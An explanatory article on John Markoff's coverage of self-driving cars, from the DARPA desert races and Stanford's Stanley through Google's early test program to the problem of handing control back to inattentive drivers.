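# John Markoff's reporting on self-driving cars and the human handoff problem

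## Robot car races and the Stanford team, 2004 to 2007

John Markoff is an American journalist who covered technology for The New York Times for 28 years, until retiring from the staff in December 2016. He reported on Silicon Valley, including personal computers, the internet and computer security. He began covering self-driving cars in 2004, when the Pentagon's research agency held a race for robot vehicles in the Mojave Desert. In an interview for Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), Markoff said that AI and robotics became "my first interest" only some time after that race, once computer security had begun to feel like the same story over and over. In *The Next Wave*, a talk for the website Edge, Markoff (2015) also counts from the 2004 race, though he adds "even longer".

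By the mid-2010s Markoff was arguing that an automated car cannot safely hand control back to a driver who has stopped paying attention. The handoff problem is the difficulty of getting that driver to take over safely in the time available.

How much the handoff problem matters depends on how much of the driving the car does. The industry grades this on a numbered scale that the standards body SAE International introduced in 2014, well after the races, and the problem arises at Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A commuter whose car holds its lane and its distance from the truck ahead must still watch the truck. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself in set conditions and the person may look away, but must take over when the car signals. For example, the person could answer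 email in a slow highway jam until the jam clears and the car signals for a driver. At Level 4, driverless operation, the car does all the driving within set areas or conditions and can stop safely without human help, as when a taxi crosses town with a passenger in the back and nobody in the front.

### The desert races

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched its Grand Challenge in 2003. The agency hoped that driverless vehicles would carry supplies through battlefields without risking drivers' lives, according to Peplow (2005) in *Robot car scoops US$2-million prize*. Society for Science's *Robots on the Road, Again* mentions a government requirement that one-third of future army vehicles be robotic. The target date was 2015, and the Pentagon missed it, according to Sonoma Index-Tribune's *Tech journalist John Markoff at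 Sonoma Speakers Series Feb. 6*.

DARPA was asking vehicles to cross well over a hundred miles of desert in under ten hours, an ambitious target given the starting point. According to Undark's *The Elusive Dream of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), a Stanford graduate student built a simple cart around 1960. The university's AI laboratory later redesigned it, and by 1971 it could travel on its own at about one mile per hour.

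*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the Stanford team's paper on the car that eventually won, describes the rules. Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford computer scientist, led the team. DARPA staff started each robot, and after that nobody could intervene in its driving. The teams first learned the route two hours before the start, when each received a CD-ROM listing coordinates, corridor widths and speed limits. In 2005 the list had 2,935 points, and the corridor varied from 3 to 30 meters across.

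That file made the race much easier because the robots did not have to find a route to the finish. They only had to stay on the road and avoid rocks at speed. DARPA also spared them from having to pass moving vehicles. When a fast robot caught up with a slow one, officials paused the slow one so the fast one could drive around it like any other obstacle.

DARPA held the first race on March 13, 2004. Fifteen vehicles set off on a 142-mile course from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, for a prize of $1 million. None got further than about seven miles, or 5% of the way. DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million and ran the race again on October 8, 2005, over a 132-mile course that started and finished in Primm.

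Twenty-three vehicles raced and five finished, whereas nineteen months earlier none had gone farther than about seven miles. According to The Auto Channel (2005), Stanford's car, Stanley, took 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds, followed by two Carnegie Mellon entries in 7:04 and 7:14 and the Gray Insurance Company's team in 7:30. The fifth finisher, TerraMax, took 12 hours and 51 minutes, which exceeded the ten-hour limit, and DARPA extended the event by a day to let it finish.

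### How Stanley drove

Before both races, DARPA told competitors that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically handle the whole course, so the Stanford team treated the contest as a software problem. Its car, Stanley, was a diesel Volkswagen Touareg with motors and electronics to work the steering, throttle, brakes and gear shifter. Five laser scanners and a color camera were mounted on the roof rack. Six computers were in the trunk, three of them running the race software.

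The lasers detected safe ground close to the car. They pointed forward and down at slightly different angles, and as the car moved, their beams swept the terrain and built up a 3D cloud of points. The software divided the ground into a grid. If two nearby points in a cell differed in height by more than a set amount (15 centimeters in one test), the software marked the cell as an obstacle. It marked a cell as drivable if the lasers had hit it but no such pair appeared, and as unknown if no beam had reached it.

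This method failed badly when applied directly. The lasers hit the ground up to 30 meters ahead, and at that distance an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt moves the measured points far up or down. Two scans of the same flat road, taken moments apart from a bouncing car, could look like a wall. Thrun and colleagues found that the simple test labeled 12.6% of ground known to be drivable as obstacle, and these false obstacles could force the car off the road. Better tilt sensors existed, but they cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

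The cheaper fix came from noticing that the errors were not random. They grew with the time between the two scans. The team therefore replaced the fixed comparison with a test of probability:

$$p(|Z_1 - Z_2| > \delta) > \alpha$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the two heights, $\delta$ is the height difference that counts as an obstacle, and $\alpha$ is a confidence threshold. In the model, the height difference is normally distributed, with a variance proportional to the time between the measurements. A large measured difference is therefore weaker evidence of an obstacle when the scans were taken further apart in time.

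To tune this model, the team had a person drive only over clear ground. The software labeled everything under the car's path as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacle. Those labels were crude, since much of the desert beside a track is flat and drivable, but they were good enough for tuning. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground that the software wrongly marked as obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, or one patch in 50,000. The share of the side strips marked as obstacle barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, which suggests that the software had not simply stopped detecting obstacles.

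Stanley's lasers could still reliably detect obstacles only to about 22 meters. That was enough for driving at 25 mph, but the team estimated from the 2004 course that the car needed to go 35 mph. The camera captured the road 70 meters out or more, but its images did not identify which parts were road, and the look of a desert road changes with the light, the surface and the dust on the lens.

The team used the laser data to train the camera system. The software took a patch of ground 10 to 20 meters ahead that laser readings indicated was safe, located it in the camera image, and used its pixels as examples of what drivable ground looked like at that moment. It grouped their colors into a few clusters, then searched the rest of the image for connected areas of similar color. The software kept relearning as new examples came in. When Stanley rolled from pavement onto grass in a qualifying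 run, the camera system adjusted in under a second.

Color is a weak guide to what a car can drive over, since grass and pavement look different but are both drivable, so the team used the camera only to adjust speed, not to steer. If the camera system found no clear corridor for 40 meters ahead, the software slowed the car to 25 mph, a speed at which the lasers' range was sufficient on its own. Other parts of the program calculated speeds based on the official limits, the sharpness of turns, the slope and the roughness of the ground, and the car drove at the lowest of all these speeds.

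To steer, the software set the front wheels parallel to the planned path and added a correction of $\arctan(kx/u)$, where $x$ is the car's sideways distance from the path, $u$ is its speed and $k$ is a constant. The correction increased with distance from the path and decreased with speed.

In the race, the camera limited Stanley to 25 mph for 13.1% of the distance. Without a camera, the car would have had to stay at or below that speed the whole way. Thrun and colleagues estimate that it would then have finished in about 7 hours and 5 minutes, perhaps eleven minutes later than it did and possibly behind one of the Carnegie Mellon cars. Stanley quite likely won the prize because its camera system learned from the lasers.

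### Markoff's ride, and who was in the car

Markoff had been a passenger in one of Stanford's test cars before the race. The ride opens the 2015 book *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Markoff contrasts machines that replace people with machines that extend what people can do. According to the Sonoma Index-Tribune's account of that opening, the Touareg was carrying Markoff and several others through the Arizona desert, with nobody steering, when it came over a rise, spun out of control and crashed into the bush. Markoff's report in the Times of September 14, 2005, datelined Florence, Arizona, puts the ride in August. That fits the Stanford team's schedule of testing in the desert near Phoenix before the race.

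The Sonoma Index-Tribune gives no technical cause for the crash. Phantom obstacles, a common software failure in testing, could have sent the car off a track, but there is no evidence that one did so on this ride.

The team counted such events and measured its progress mainly by the average distance between "catastrophic failures", meaning moments when a human driver had to intervene. That distance was about one mile in December 2004 and 20 miles by July 2005. The car then drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event in late September without a failure. For a passenger in August, the car's reliability was somewhere between those last two levels.

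Because the team had kept Stanley street legal, it had a safety driver, a trained person who sits in a test car and intervenes when it errs. Buttons near the driver's seat switched off computer control of the brakes, throttle or steering, and an emergency switch returned the whole car to manual control, so the driver could take over at any time. This was about the easiest kind of handoff, since the driver's only job was to wait for it.

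On race day the seat was empty, so the contest had no handoff at all. Officials in a chase vehicle could stop a robot by radio, but they could not drive it. Early in the race Stanley's laser data stalled repeatedly, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds at a time, and phantom obstacles appeared on the map. Four times the car swerved noticeably, and once it drove briefly up on the bank beside the road. In testing, a safety driver might well have grabbed the wheel. In the race the car carried on, lost some time and won anyway. (The bank, luckily, was drivable.)

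Markoff's coverage focused on what the result meant for artificial intelligence. In *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People*, published in the Times six days after the race, Markoff (2005) presented the five finishers as a major victory for a field with a long record of disappointment. He credited a move away from logic and fixed rules toward probability and statistics. Stanley's obstacle test clearly shows the benefit of this move, since the statistical method eliminated most of the false walls that a fixed rule had detected on flat road. But the race took place in an empty desert, and Thrun and colleagues wrote that Stanley could not drive in traffic and that its software could not tell tall grass from rocks.

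### Traffic, intersections and maps in 2007

DARPA's next race, the Urban Challenge, tested the robots in traffic. It took place on November 3, 2007, on the streets of a closed air force base in Victorville, California, where the robots shared the road with one another and with cars driven by people. The race was modeled on a military supply convoy. Lawrence Burns's book *Autonomy*, in an excerpt on the e-book site Litres, describes a bomb going off ahead of the trucks, which then have to find a way around without hitting medics, civilians or each other. According to the same excerpt, the algorithms from the desert races assumed that the robots' surroundings did not move.

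When other cars are moving, a map of their positions goes out of date at once. At a four-way stop, the software had to detect which cars had arrived first, wait its turn and then check whether the way was clear. To merge, it had to estimate where an approaching car would be several seconds later. Stanley had not faced these tasks in 2005, when the only other robot it met was stopped to let it pass.

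DARPA also replaced the single corridor that cars had followed with a digital map of the road network, including its lanes and stop signs, and then gave the teams a list of checkpoints to visit. The software had to choose its own route between checkpoints and choose another if the road was blocked. It could also use the map to anticipate intersections before any sensor could detect them.

Carnegie Mellon won this time, and Stanford's new car, Junior, came second. Again nobody rode in the cars, so one that got stuck at an intersection had to recover on its own or wait for officials to step in. *The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge* (Montemerlo, Becker et al., 2008) describes Junior's design. Its authors include Thrun, Dmitri Dolgov and Anthony Levandowski, all of whom Google later hired to build cars for public roads.

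## The October 2010 report on Google's self-driving cars

On October 9, 2010, Markoff revealed in the Times that Google was secretly testing automated cars on public roads in California. He reported that seven test cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with occasional human control, and 1,000 miles with none. A safety driver sat behind the wheel and a technician in the passenger seat, according to Physics Today's *Google developing robotic cars* (2010). The cars had also driven San Francisco's famously twisting Lombard Street, according to Niedermeyer's *The End Of Driving Is At Hand(s Free)* (2010). Markoff mentioned one accident, in which another vehicle hit a stopped Google car from behind at a traffic light, according to Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010).

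Google announced the project the same day in a blog post, "What we're driving at," by Thrun, who now led it. The company wanted to prevent accidents, give people more free time and cut carbon emissions, according to VentureBeat. Thrun also called the work "very much in the experimental stage" (The Next Web, *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!*, 2010). The engineering lead was Chris Urmson, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that won the Urban Challenge, according to Burns's *Autonomy* (2018). The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) put the team at roughly 15 people, eight with ties to the university. It also counted eight cars, seven Toyota Priuses and an Audi TT, so the seven Markoff reported may have been only the Priuses.

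### How Markoff found the project

In a 2015 interview with Todd Bishop of the technology site GeekWire, Markoff said he "stumbled across the program." Harris, in *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google’s First Self-Driving Car*, writes that Markoff discovered it in 2010 and then got a ride in one of the cars. Neither account names a person or a clue that led him to it.

The cars drove in public view, and a San Francisco man reportedly spotted one in November 2009, according to The Next Web. They were easy to mistake for the camera cars Google already used to photograph streets for its Street View service, and Niedermeyer had to tell readers that the Prius in the picture was not one of those. Two weeks before the article, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had told a conference, "Your car should drive itself." Weintraub (2010), in *Would you let Google drive you to work?*, found the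 remark off-topic at the time.

The ride and the same-day blog post suggest that Google cooperated once Markoff had the story. This affects how far the article's figures can be trusted. Markoff saw one trip himself, but the mileage and accident count almost certainly came from Google, because California did not yet require companies to report them.

### The test ride

According to Olney (2014), Markoff's car merged into heavy traffic on Highway 101 in Silicon Valley, left a few exits later and drove through Mountain View, stopping for lights and stop signs. When a cyclist ran a red light, the safety driver took the wheel. Templeton (2010) reports in *Google robocar breakthrough* that the sensor data later showed that the car had detected the bicycle and would probably have avoided it.

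Google told its safety drivers to take over at any hint of danger, so some interventions were unnecessary, and counting them all makes the software look worse than it was. Engineers could correct for this by using the recorded data to work out what the car would have done if left alone. Templeton recommended this kind of check, and a reader commenting on his post asked how many times the cars would have crashed if people had trusted the computer. Templeton agreed that this was "the big question," which the 140,000 miles of driving did not resolve.

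The handoff in the cyclist incident succeeded, but it was an easy one like those in Stanley's tests, because the safety driver was already watching the road.

### Driving from a map

Google's cars depended on maps far more detailed than the route file that DARPA had given Stanley. To make them, a person first drove each road in a car with the same kinds of sensors as the self-driving cars. According to Templeton's *Google Robocars*, Google's data centers turned the recordings into a model of the street and its curbs, signs, trees and lane markings, accurate to about a centimeter. People then marked features such as stoplights and crosswalks, and the car carried the relevant part of the map on its hard drive.

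On the road, a laser on the roof spun ten times a second and measured about 100,000 points per turn, each accurate to 5 centimeters, according to LWN. The software matched these points to the stored map to locate the car more precisely than GPS could. The map also helped the software distinguish moving objects, such as pedestrians, from the fixed objects already recorded on it, such as lampposts. The map supplied the location of each traffic light, and a camera detected the light's color. Radar tracked other vehicles.

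In a 2011 interview for Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training*, Urmson said the mapping was a way to "bootstrap some common sense into the car." The software no longer had to work out from scratch whether a shape beside the road was a stop sign. But the method depended on the map being current. Urmson said the car would probably get confused if a highway department shifted the lanes half a lane to the left. Templeton listed similar cases, including detours, new signs and a police officer redirecting traffic. He expected that the car would avoid hitting anything but might be unable to work out where to go, so the occupant would have to decide.

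The cars already had a handoff problem in 2010, at least in principle. Google could manage it because it paid two people to watch every trip. When asked about unexpected events without those people aboard, Urmson said the team had not "really addressed that issue yet."

John Leonard, who led MIT's team in the Urban Challenge, admired the cars' performance at highway speeds but thought the maps made the task very different from sending out a robot with little prior information. He pointed out that a vehicle in the 1990s had driven 98.2% of the way across the United States without human intervention. A high percentage of automated miles was therefore not new in 2010. Leonard worried about the remainder, such as when a box falls off a truck and the car has a split second to choose between hitting it and swerving.

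### What the mileage meant

Markoff told Bishop in 2015 that Google's cars had secretly driven "close to half a million miles," largely at night, before he found them. He had reported 140,000 miles in 2010, and the earlier figure is almost certainly right. Scientific American reported a total of only a little over 240,000 kilometers, or about 150,000 miles, in 2011. The total had passed 700,000 miles by 2014, so Markoff was probably remembering a figure from between those years.

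The 1,000 miles without human control were more likely ten shorter drives than one long one, although Templeton called them a "1,000 mile stretch." According to Waymo (2020), the company the project later became, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the engineers when the project began in early 2009 to complete ten difficult 100-mile routes in California with no intervention. The team finished its first route in December 2009 and its last in mid-2010, a few months before Markoff's article.

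The engineers could also repeat a route until they completed it, according to the podcast Search Engine's *Are you a good driver?* (2026). After failing one route, they went back to the office, set out again at about 11 p.m. and finished it by 1 a.m., when there was presumably less traffic.

Retries make a big difference. Suppose that interventions happen at random, on average once every $m$ miles. The chance of driving $d$ miles without one is then

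$$P = e^{-d/m}$$

If $m$ is 100 miles, a car has a 37% chance of completing a 100-mile route without intervention, and a team would need about 27 attempts to complete all ten routes. The chance of driving 1,000 miles without intervention is about 1 in 22,000. Google did not publish its intervention rate, so the 100-mile figure is only an illustration. But a car that needed help fairly often could still have met the founders' challenge, which was designed to show that each route was possible, not that the car could drive it reliably.

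### Who built the cars

Markoff described the project as Thrun's brainchild. Harris found that much of the hardware came from 510 Systems, a small company in Berkeley, and that Google kept the company's role quiet. Anthony Levandowski had founded 510 Systems with two other engineers, and in 2007 he also went to work on Google's maps.

In 2008 the company automated a Prius for a television show, to deliver a pizza from San Francisco to Treasure Island across the Bay Bridge. Levandowski had the 25-minute route mapped by laser in advance, much as Google later did with its own routes. The car could not predict what other road users would do, so police cleared the traffic and escorted it. It crossed the bridge and then scraped a wall on the exit ramp. (According to one of the engineers, nobody had told the robot how big it was.)

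Within months, Page and Brin were paying for a self-driving car project at Google. 510 Systems did almost all of the hardware integration while Google's engineers wrote the software. Google bought the company in October 2011 without announcing it, and required some employees to sign agreements not to discuss the purchase. The purchase became public partly because an official in Nevada noticed that one of the Priuses Google wanted to license still belonged to 510 Systems on paper.

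Harris concludes that Levandowski was the real driving force behind the project. Thrun, however, told Search Engine that Page proposed it. Thrun said he refused at first because he feared that a car designed for empty desert would kill someone in downtown San Francisco, but gave in when he could not find a technical reason why it was impossible. By either account, calling the project Thrun's "brainchild" gave him too much credit, though he did lead it. Markoff's article was incomplete on this point, and Google had helped to keep it incomplete.

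### The early accidents

The claim of a single accident is harder to assess. According to Salon's *Google engineer triggered self-driving car accident that went unreported* (2018), Charles Duhigg reported in a 2018 New Yorker article that former Google executives recalled more than a dozen accidents, at least three of them serious. Markoff's article was badly wrong if most of these had happened by October 2010, but the executives' total came without dates, and the worst crash Duhigg described was in 2011.

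Before that crash, Levandowski had changed the software so he could take the cars on routes that were otherwise off-limits. Isaac Taylor, a Google executive, objected, and the two went for a ride to settle the argument. On a freeway, their Prius boxed in a Toyota Camry that was trying to merge. A human driver could have slowed down to let it in, but the software was not prepared for the situation. The Camry swerved onto the shoulder, then spun across the freeway. Levandowski, the safety driver, swerved hard to avoid it, and Taylor suffered a spinal injury that required several operations. Google called the crash "an unfortunate single-car accident" in which the other car had failed to yield. The crash reflects badly on Google's testing but has no bearing on what Markoff wrote the year before.

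Another crash may well have happened before the article appeared. KITT, one of Google's first test cars, braked suddenly because its software could not tell a yellow light from a red one, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Two Google employees later sought medical treatment, and the car never went back on the road. Duhigg does not date the crash, but the car's name suggests that it happened early, since the team soon switched from naming its cars to numbering them, according to Search Engine.

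KITT's crash could be the accident that Markoff reported. Both were rear-end collisions at traffic lights, and in 2011 Scientific American still reported only one accident, also a rear-end collision. If they were the same accident, Markoff had the right number but an incomplete explanation, because a car that brakes hard after misreading a light is partly responsible for being hit, unlike one that has stopped normally. If KITT's crash was a separate accident from before October 2010, his count was also too low.

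Google's later statements do little to show which account is true. In July 2015 the company announced what it called the first injury accident involving one of its self-driving cars, according to KSL's *Google self-driving car involved in first injury accident*. By then it had reported 14 collisions, 11 of them rear-end collisions (The Hindu), and had said that none was its fault (Fortune, 2015). That is hard to reconcile with Duhigg's account of the KITT crash. Taylor's injury is easier to reconcile with the announcement, because his car apparently hit nothing.

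### Who is driving?

Nine days after the article, *Who's Driving?* (Denning, 2010), a post on a University of North Carolina criminal law blog, discussed who was legally the driver of a self-driving car. California officials had already given the Times an answer. According to Templeton, they agreed that the tests were legal as long as a person was watching and remained responsible. In effect, the law could treat the automation as a more advanced cruise control and the safety driver as the driver.

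This answer could cover test cars, but not a car whose occupant was free to look away. Google lobbied Nevada to become the first state to explicitly allow self-driving cars, and Nevada passed a law in 2011. California followed in 2012. Governor Jerry Brown rode to the bill signing at Google's headquarters in one of the company's cars, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2015).

Harris later used public records requests to find out how Google had dealt with the regulators, and discussed the results with Knight Science Journalism, a program at MIT. Google had chosen the route and the road and weather conditions for its Nevada driving test in May 2012. Even so, the car switched to manual control twice. In one case, construction work partly blocked the road, the kind of change that a stored map would not show. The car stopped, and the Google engineer in the driver's seat took over. Nevada then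 issued the country's first license for testing self-driving cars.

Harris thought that states hoping for economic benefits had been lenient with Google, and that Nevada had accepted much of its input on the rules. California was less accommodating. In 2014 Google proposed that the state accept computer simulations, which it said could cover far more situations, in place of some physical tests. The company also tried to persuade officials that they did not need reports of "disengagements," when a car hands control back to its human driver. California kept the reporting requirement.

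## Google's employee trial and Markoff's handoff argument, 2012 to 2017

By the fall of 2012, Google's software drove well enough on freeways that the company wanted people outside the project to try it. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial. The volunteers, all Google employees, used the project's Lexus SUVs for the freeway part of their commutes. They drove to the freeway and merged manually, then settled in one lane and switched on the automation.

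Google told the employees that the technology was at an early stage, and that they had to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do this and knew cameras were filming them. They also had two hours of training, according to Urmson in *How a driverless car sees the road*. They could take their hands off the wheel, but Google would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*.

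### What the cameras recorded

The volunteers loved the cars. One woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work because traffic no longer exhausted her. A Porsche owner who had called the project "stupid" did not want to give Google's car back (Vanian, 2016, *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars*).

The video was less encouraging. Urmson's favorite example was a man who noticed that his phone was running low. With the car going 65 mph, he turned around to get a laptop out of his backpack, turned around again for the cable, and plugged the phone into the laptop. Dave (2017) reports in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that other drivers napped, put on makeup or fiddled with their phones at up to 56 mph. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, first showed these videos publicly in October 2017.

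Markoff had published stranger details that June in a Times article, "Robot Cars Can't Count on Us in an Emergency." *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes the passage, in which employees climb into the back seat, climb out of an open window and kiss while the car is moving. Markoff's sources were two former Google engineers. He had also told Bishop in 2015 that some employees fell asleep, which Krafcik's videos later confirmed. Google's own post in October 2015 mentioned "silly behavior" but not sleep.

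Urmson put the number of testers at 100 in his talk and 140 a year later. He did not say how many of them misbehaved, so the trial shows that some drivers stopped watching within weeks, but not what share did.

The date of the trial is also unclear. Google's post gives fall 2012, and *Audi’s new A8 shows how robocars can work with humans* (Kirkpatrick, 2017) dates the problem to 2012, but Urmson and Krafcik say 2013. These dates are consistent if the trial began in late 2012 and ran into 2013. Markoff told Bishop that it began in early 2014, which is almost certainly too late, because Google had already acted on the results by then. He may have been counting back from the new car that Google announced in 2014.

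### The car without a steering wheel

Google had planned to sell highway automation as a quick way into the market. Krafcik, who did not join until 2015, said the company dropped the plan a couple of days after the napping incident. *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google* (Urmson, 2016) dates the decision to 2013 and gives a second motive: a car that did all the driving could also serve people who cannot drive. The trial probably triggered the change, but Google had other reasons to favor it.

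The new prototype was a bubble-shaped electric two-seater with a top speed of 25 mph, according to Lincoln Daily News. It had a foam front, a flexible windshield and backup systems for steering and braking. Passengers had a button to make the car pull over and another for an emergency stop. Markoff described it as having no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, which was true of the design, but the cars on public roads had removable controls for test drivers because California required that a person be able to drive them, according to 99% Invisible.

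The low speed made the driver easier to do without. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 25 mph it has about 15% of the energy it has at 65 mph. A confused car can also stop on a quiet street much more safely than in a freeway lane. Markoff thought the design might work in a city center, where 25 mph is fast enough. (He gave average traffic speeds of 17 and 18 mph for San Francisco and New York.)

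### Markoff's argument

Markoff's argument, both to Bishop and in the 2017 article, starts from the trial. When automation works well, people stop paying attention to the road. Eventually the car reaches a situation it cannot handle and returns control to the driver. A person who is asleep or playing World of Warcraft will not take the wheel "in a quarter of a second." Even someone who grabs it quickly may not know what is happening around the car, which is what Krafcik meant when he said drivers had "lost contextual awareness."

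Decades of research outside Google also support the first step. According to Lowy (2016), in *Are humans ready for self-driving cars?*, this research shows that people struggle to concentrate on monitoring a system that rarely fails, and that their attention is more likely to lapse as the system gets more reliable. Urmson likewise concluded from the trial that better technology makes drivers less reliable.

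The last step depends on time and distance. If a car traveling at speed $v$ signals for help at distance $d$ from a hazard, the handoff works only if

$$t_{\text{takeover}} + t_{\text{maneuver}} < \frac{d}{v}$$

where the two times are how long the person needs to regain control and how long the car then needs to brake or steer clear. At 65 mph a car covers about 29 meters a second, or 145 meters in five seconds. Engineering Ethics Blog, in a commentary on Markoff's article, reports that even people who are mentally prepared can need that long to adjust to the feel of the steering.

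Google's 2015 post gave longer times. It cited the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's finding that drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in which some participants took up to 17 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels 232 meters in eight seconds and nearly 500 meters in 17. But the 17-second figure is for the slowest responses and is a poor guide to how long a typical driver takes.

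Urmson told the Senate that the prototype's sensors could see as far as two football fields, or about 180 meters. A car at 65 mph covers that in a little over six seconds. For a hazard that no map records, such as a box in the road, better software cannot give the driver much more warning than that without better sensors. But a car with a good map can announce a freeway exit or a known construction site a minute in advance. Markoff's argument is therefore much stronger for unexpected hazards than for handoffs that the car can plan.

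### Drivers who no longer drive

In 2017 the engineer David Rosenthal, who writes DSHR's Blog, argued that the handoff problem gets worse as the technology improves. He imagined mass-market cars three times better than Waymo's were then. A typical person would face a handoff once in 15,000 miles, or less than once a year. If people drove only when the car needed them to, they would drive perhaps 50 times in their lives. At an average handoff, they would have driven only 25 times before and would have to take over in a situation the software could not handle. Test drivers had more than a decade of experience.

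Aviation shows that the worry about skill is reasonable. Airlines encourage pilots to practice flying by hand, according to 99% Invisible. Even trained crews can fail when automation stops unexpectedly. Rob Molloy, a crash investigator at the National Transportation Safety Board, pointed to Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected after a fault in its airspeed sensors. The confused pilots stalled a plane that could still fly, and 228 people died.

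But a car with harder handoffs is not necessarily more dangerous. Suppose a car needs $r$ handoffs per mile and the driver fails a fraction $q$ of them, so there are $rq$ failed handoffs per mile. If the car improves until it needs a third as many handoffs, failures become more common only if $q$ more than triples, which is impossible if drivers were already failing more than a third of the time. Rosenthal's argument also assumes that people stop driving altogether between handoffs, whereas Google's commuters still drove to the freeway every day.

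### Watching the road and answering an alarm

Google's volunteers were using partial automation (Level 2), so the cameras recorded a failure to supervise. Conditional automation (Level 3) depends on people responding to a timely takeover request. The trial did not show that people fail to do this, because Google's accounts describe no cases in which a driver received such a request and failed to respond.

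Krafcik nevertheless said the videos convinced the company that a system relying on alerts was unsafe. This was an inference from one kind of automation to another, but a reasonable guess. Someone who climbs into the back seat when told to watch the road is unlikely to be more attentive when told it is fine to look away, and a sleeping driver is a problem at either level of automation.

Rosenthal distinguishes two kinds of handoff in a reply to a reader. Either the computer detects a problem and passes control to the human, or the human detects it and takes control from the computer. Only the second protects against errors the software does not detect.

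Joshua Brown was killed in Florida in May 2016 while using Autopilot, the partial automation in his Tesla, when a truck turned across the highway. Neither he nor Autopilot braked. The truck driver said that after the crash he heard a Harry Potter video playing in the car. Missy Cummings, who studied people's use of automation at Duke University, took Brown's failure to brake as a sign that his mind was elsewhere, and called drivers in partly automated cars "a disaster in the making." The crash supports Markoff's argument about inattention, but a takeover request could not have helped unless the car had first recognized the danger.

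### Takeover experiments

Miller, Sun and colleagues tested the response to an alarm directly in *Distraction Becomes Engagement in Automated Driving*. They put 48 Stanford students aged 18 to 24 in a driving simulator for 40 minutes, and the simulated car drove itself for three stretches of eight and a half minutes. Each student spent one stretch reading on a tablet, one watching a film and one supervising the car, in varying order. At the end of each stretch, a voice and a visual signal told the student to take over. The car released control five seconds later, whether or not the student had pressed a button to accept. Soon afterward, another car cut in or a pedestrian stepped out.

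The activity made a significant difference to takeover time only in the third stretch. Students who had been supervising pressed the button after an average of 3.74 seconds, compared with 4.72 for readers and 4.77 for film watchers. The experimenters recorded anyone who did not press it as taking five seconds, so the true averages for the slower groups could be higher.

Readers and film watchers took over more slowly but did not react significantly later to the hazard. All but two of the 48 students avoided the pedestrian. Five seconds was apparently enough for people who were awake, young and expecting the signal.

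In the third stretch, 13 of the 16 students who were supervising showed signs of drowsiness, compared with three of the 32 who were reading or watching. (The paper's summary gives 27% and 6%, which are shares of all 48 students.) The test was fairly loose, since two yawns counted, as did closing the eyes for more than five seconds. Still, these signs appeared in less than half an hour of automated driving on a dull road, which makes the sleepers in Google's trial less surprising. This also suggests that Google's rule for its volunteers, to watch and do nothing else, is one of the hardest to follow.

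These results are evidence against a broad version of Markoff's claim, that distracted people cannot take over safely. They are weaker evidence against the version about surprises, because Miller and colleagues deliberately tested planned handoffs, in which the car kept driving until the person had control. They warned that a sudden handoff could be riskier for someone absorbed in a film. They also cite a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, in which drivers with less time to take over reacted faster but generally made worse decisions, so a short takeover time can be a sign of haste.

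Another Stanford experiment used a real car. According to Popular Science's *New study*, 22 drivers took control at the start of a 15-second course with a straight section and a lane change. While the car was driving itself, the researchers made the steering more sensitive, as it would be at a higher speed. Drivers tended to overshoot the lane change and then had to correct with many more back-and-forth movements of the wheel.

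These drivers had difficulty even though they were not asleep or watching a film. They were used to how the car had responded to the wheel before, and knowing that the response had changed did not fix the problem. So a takeover is not complete when the person looks up and grabs the wheel. Nobody left the course, however, and the problem would be smaller if the car handed over at the speed at which the person last drove.

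### Removing the driver

Google's answer was to have no handoff. Urmson told 99% Invisible that taking out the driver removes "a part of the system that you can't design." Dmitri Dolgov, an engineer on the original Google project who became Waymo's co-chief executive, still held this view in The Michigan Engineer's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025), where he says that a car either needs a human driver behind the wheel or does not, and calls everything else "nuance."

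Without a driver to take over, the software must handle everything the driver used to. Urmson estimated that American drivers make a mistake leading to a crash about once in 100,000 miles, which is roughly how often a driver-assistance system has to step in. A self-driving car makes about ten decisions a second, or 1,000 a mile, so over the same distance it must get 100 million decisions right. He used this to argue that gradually improving driver assistance would never produce a driverless car. The gap is probably smaller than it sounds, because decisions a tenth of a second apart are mostly the same and the car can often correct a bad one before it matters.

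By contrast, Raj Rajkumar, who worked on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon, thought cars would automate more and more situations until the last step was so small that "one would barely notice." Nadine Sarter, a human factors engineer, wanted to keep a driver who could at least intervene, with automation designed as a "team player." Their approach keeps a person available for cases the software cannot handle, but it requires solving the handoff problem.

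### A guardian for the driver

Markoff preferred to keep the person driving. He told Bishop about Toyota's $50 million in funding for research at Stanford and MIT on what the company called intelligent cars. He said the car would have a "guardian angel," like a driving instructor who lets the student drive but steps in to prevent a mistake. His book distinguishes this approach, intelligence augmentation (IA), from artificial intelligence that takes the human out of the loop. He thought this was a hard problem, but probably easier to solve than replacing the driver.

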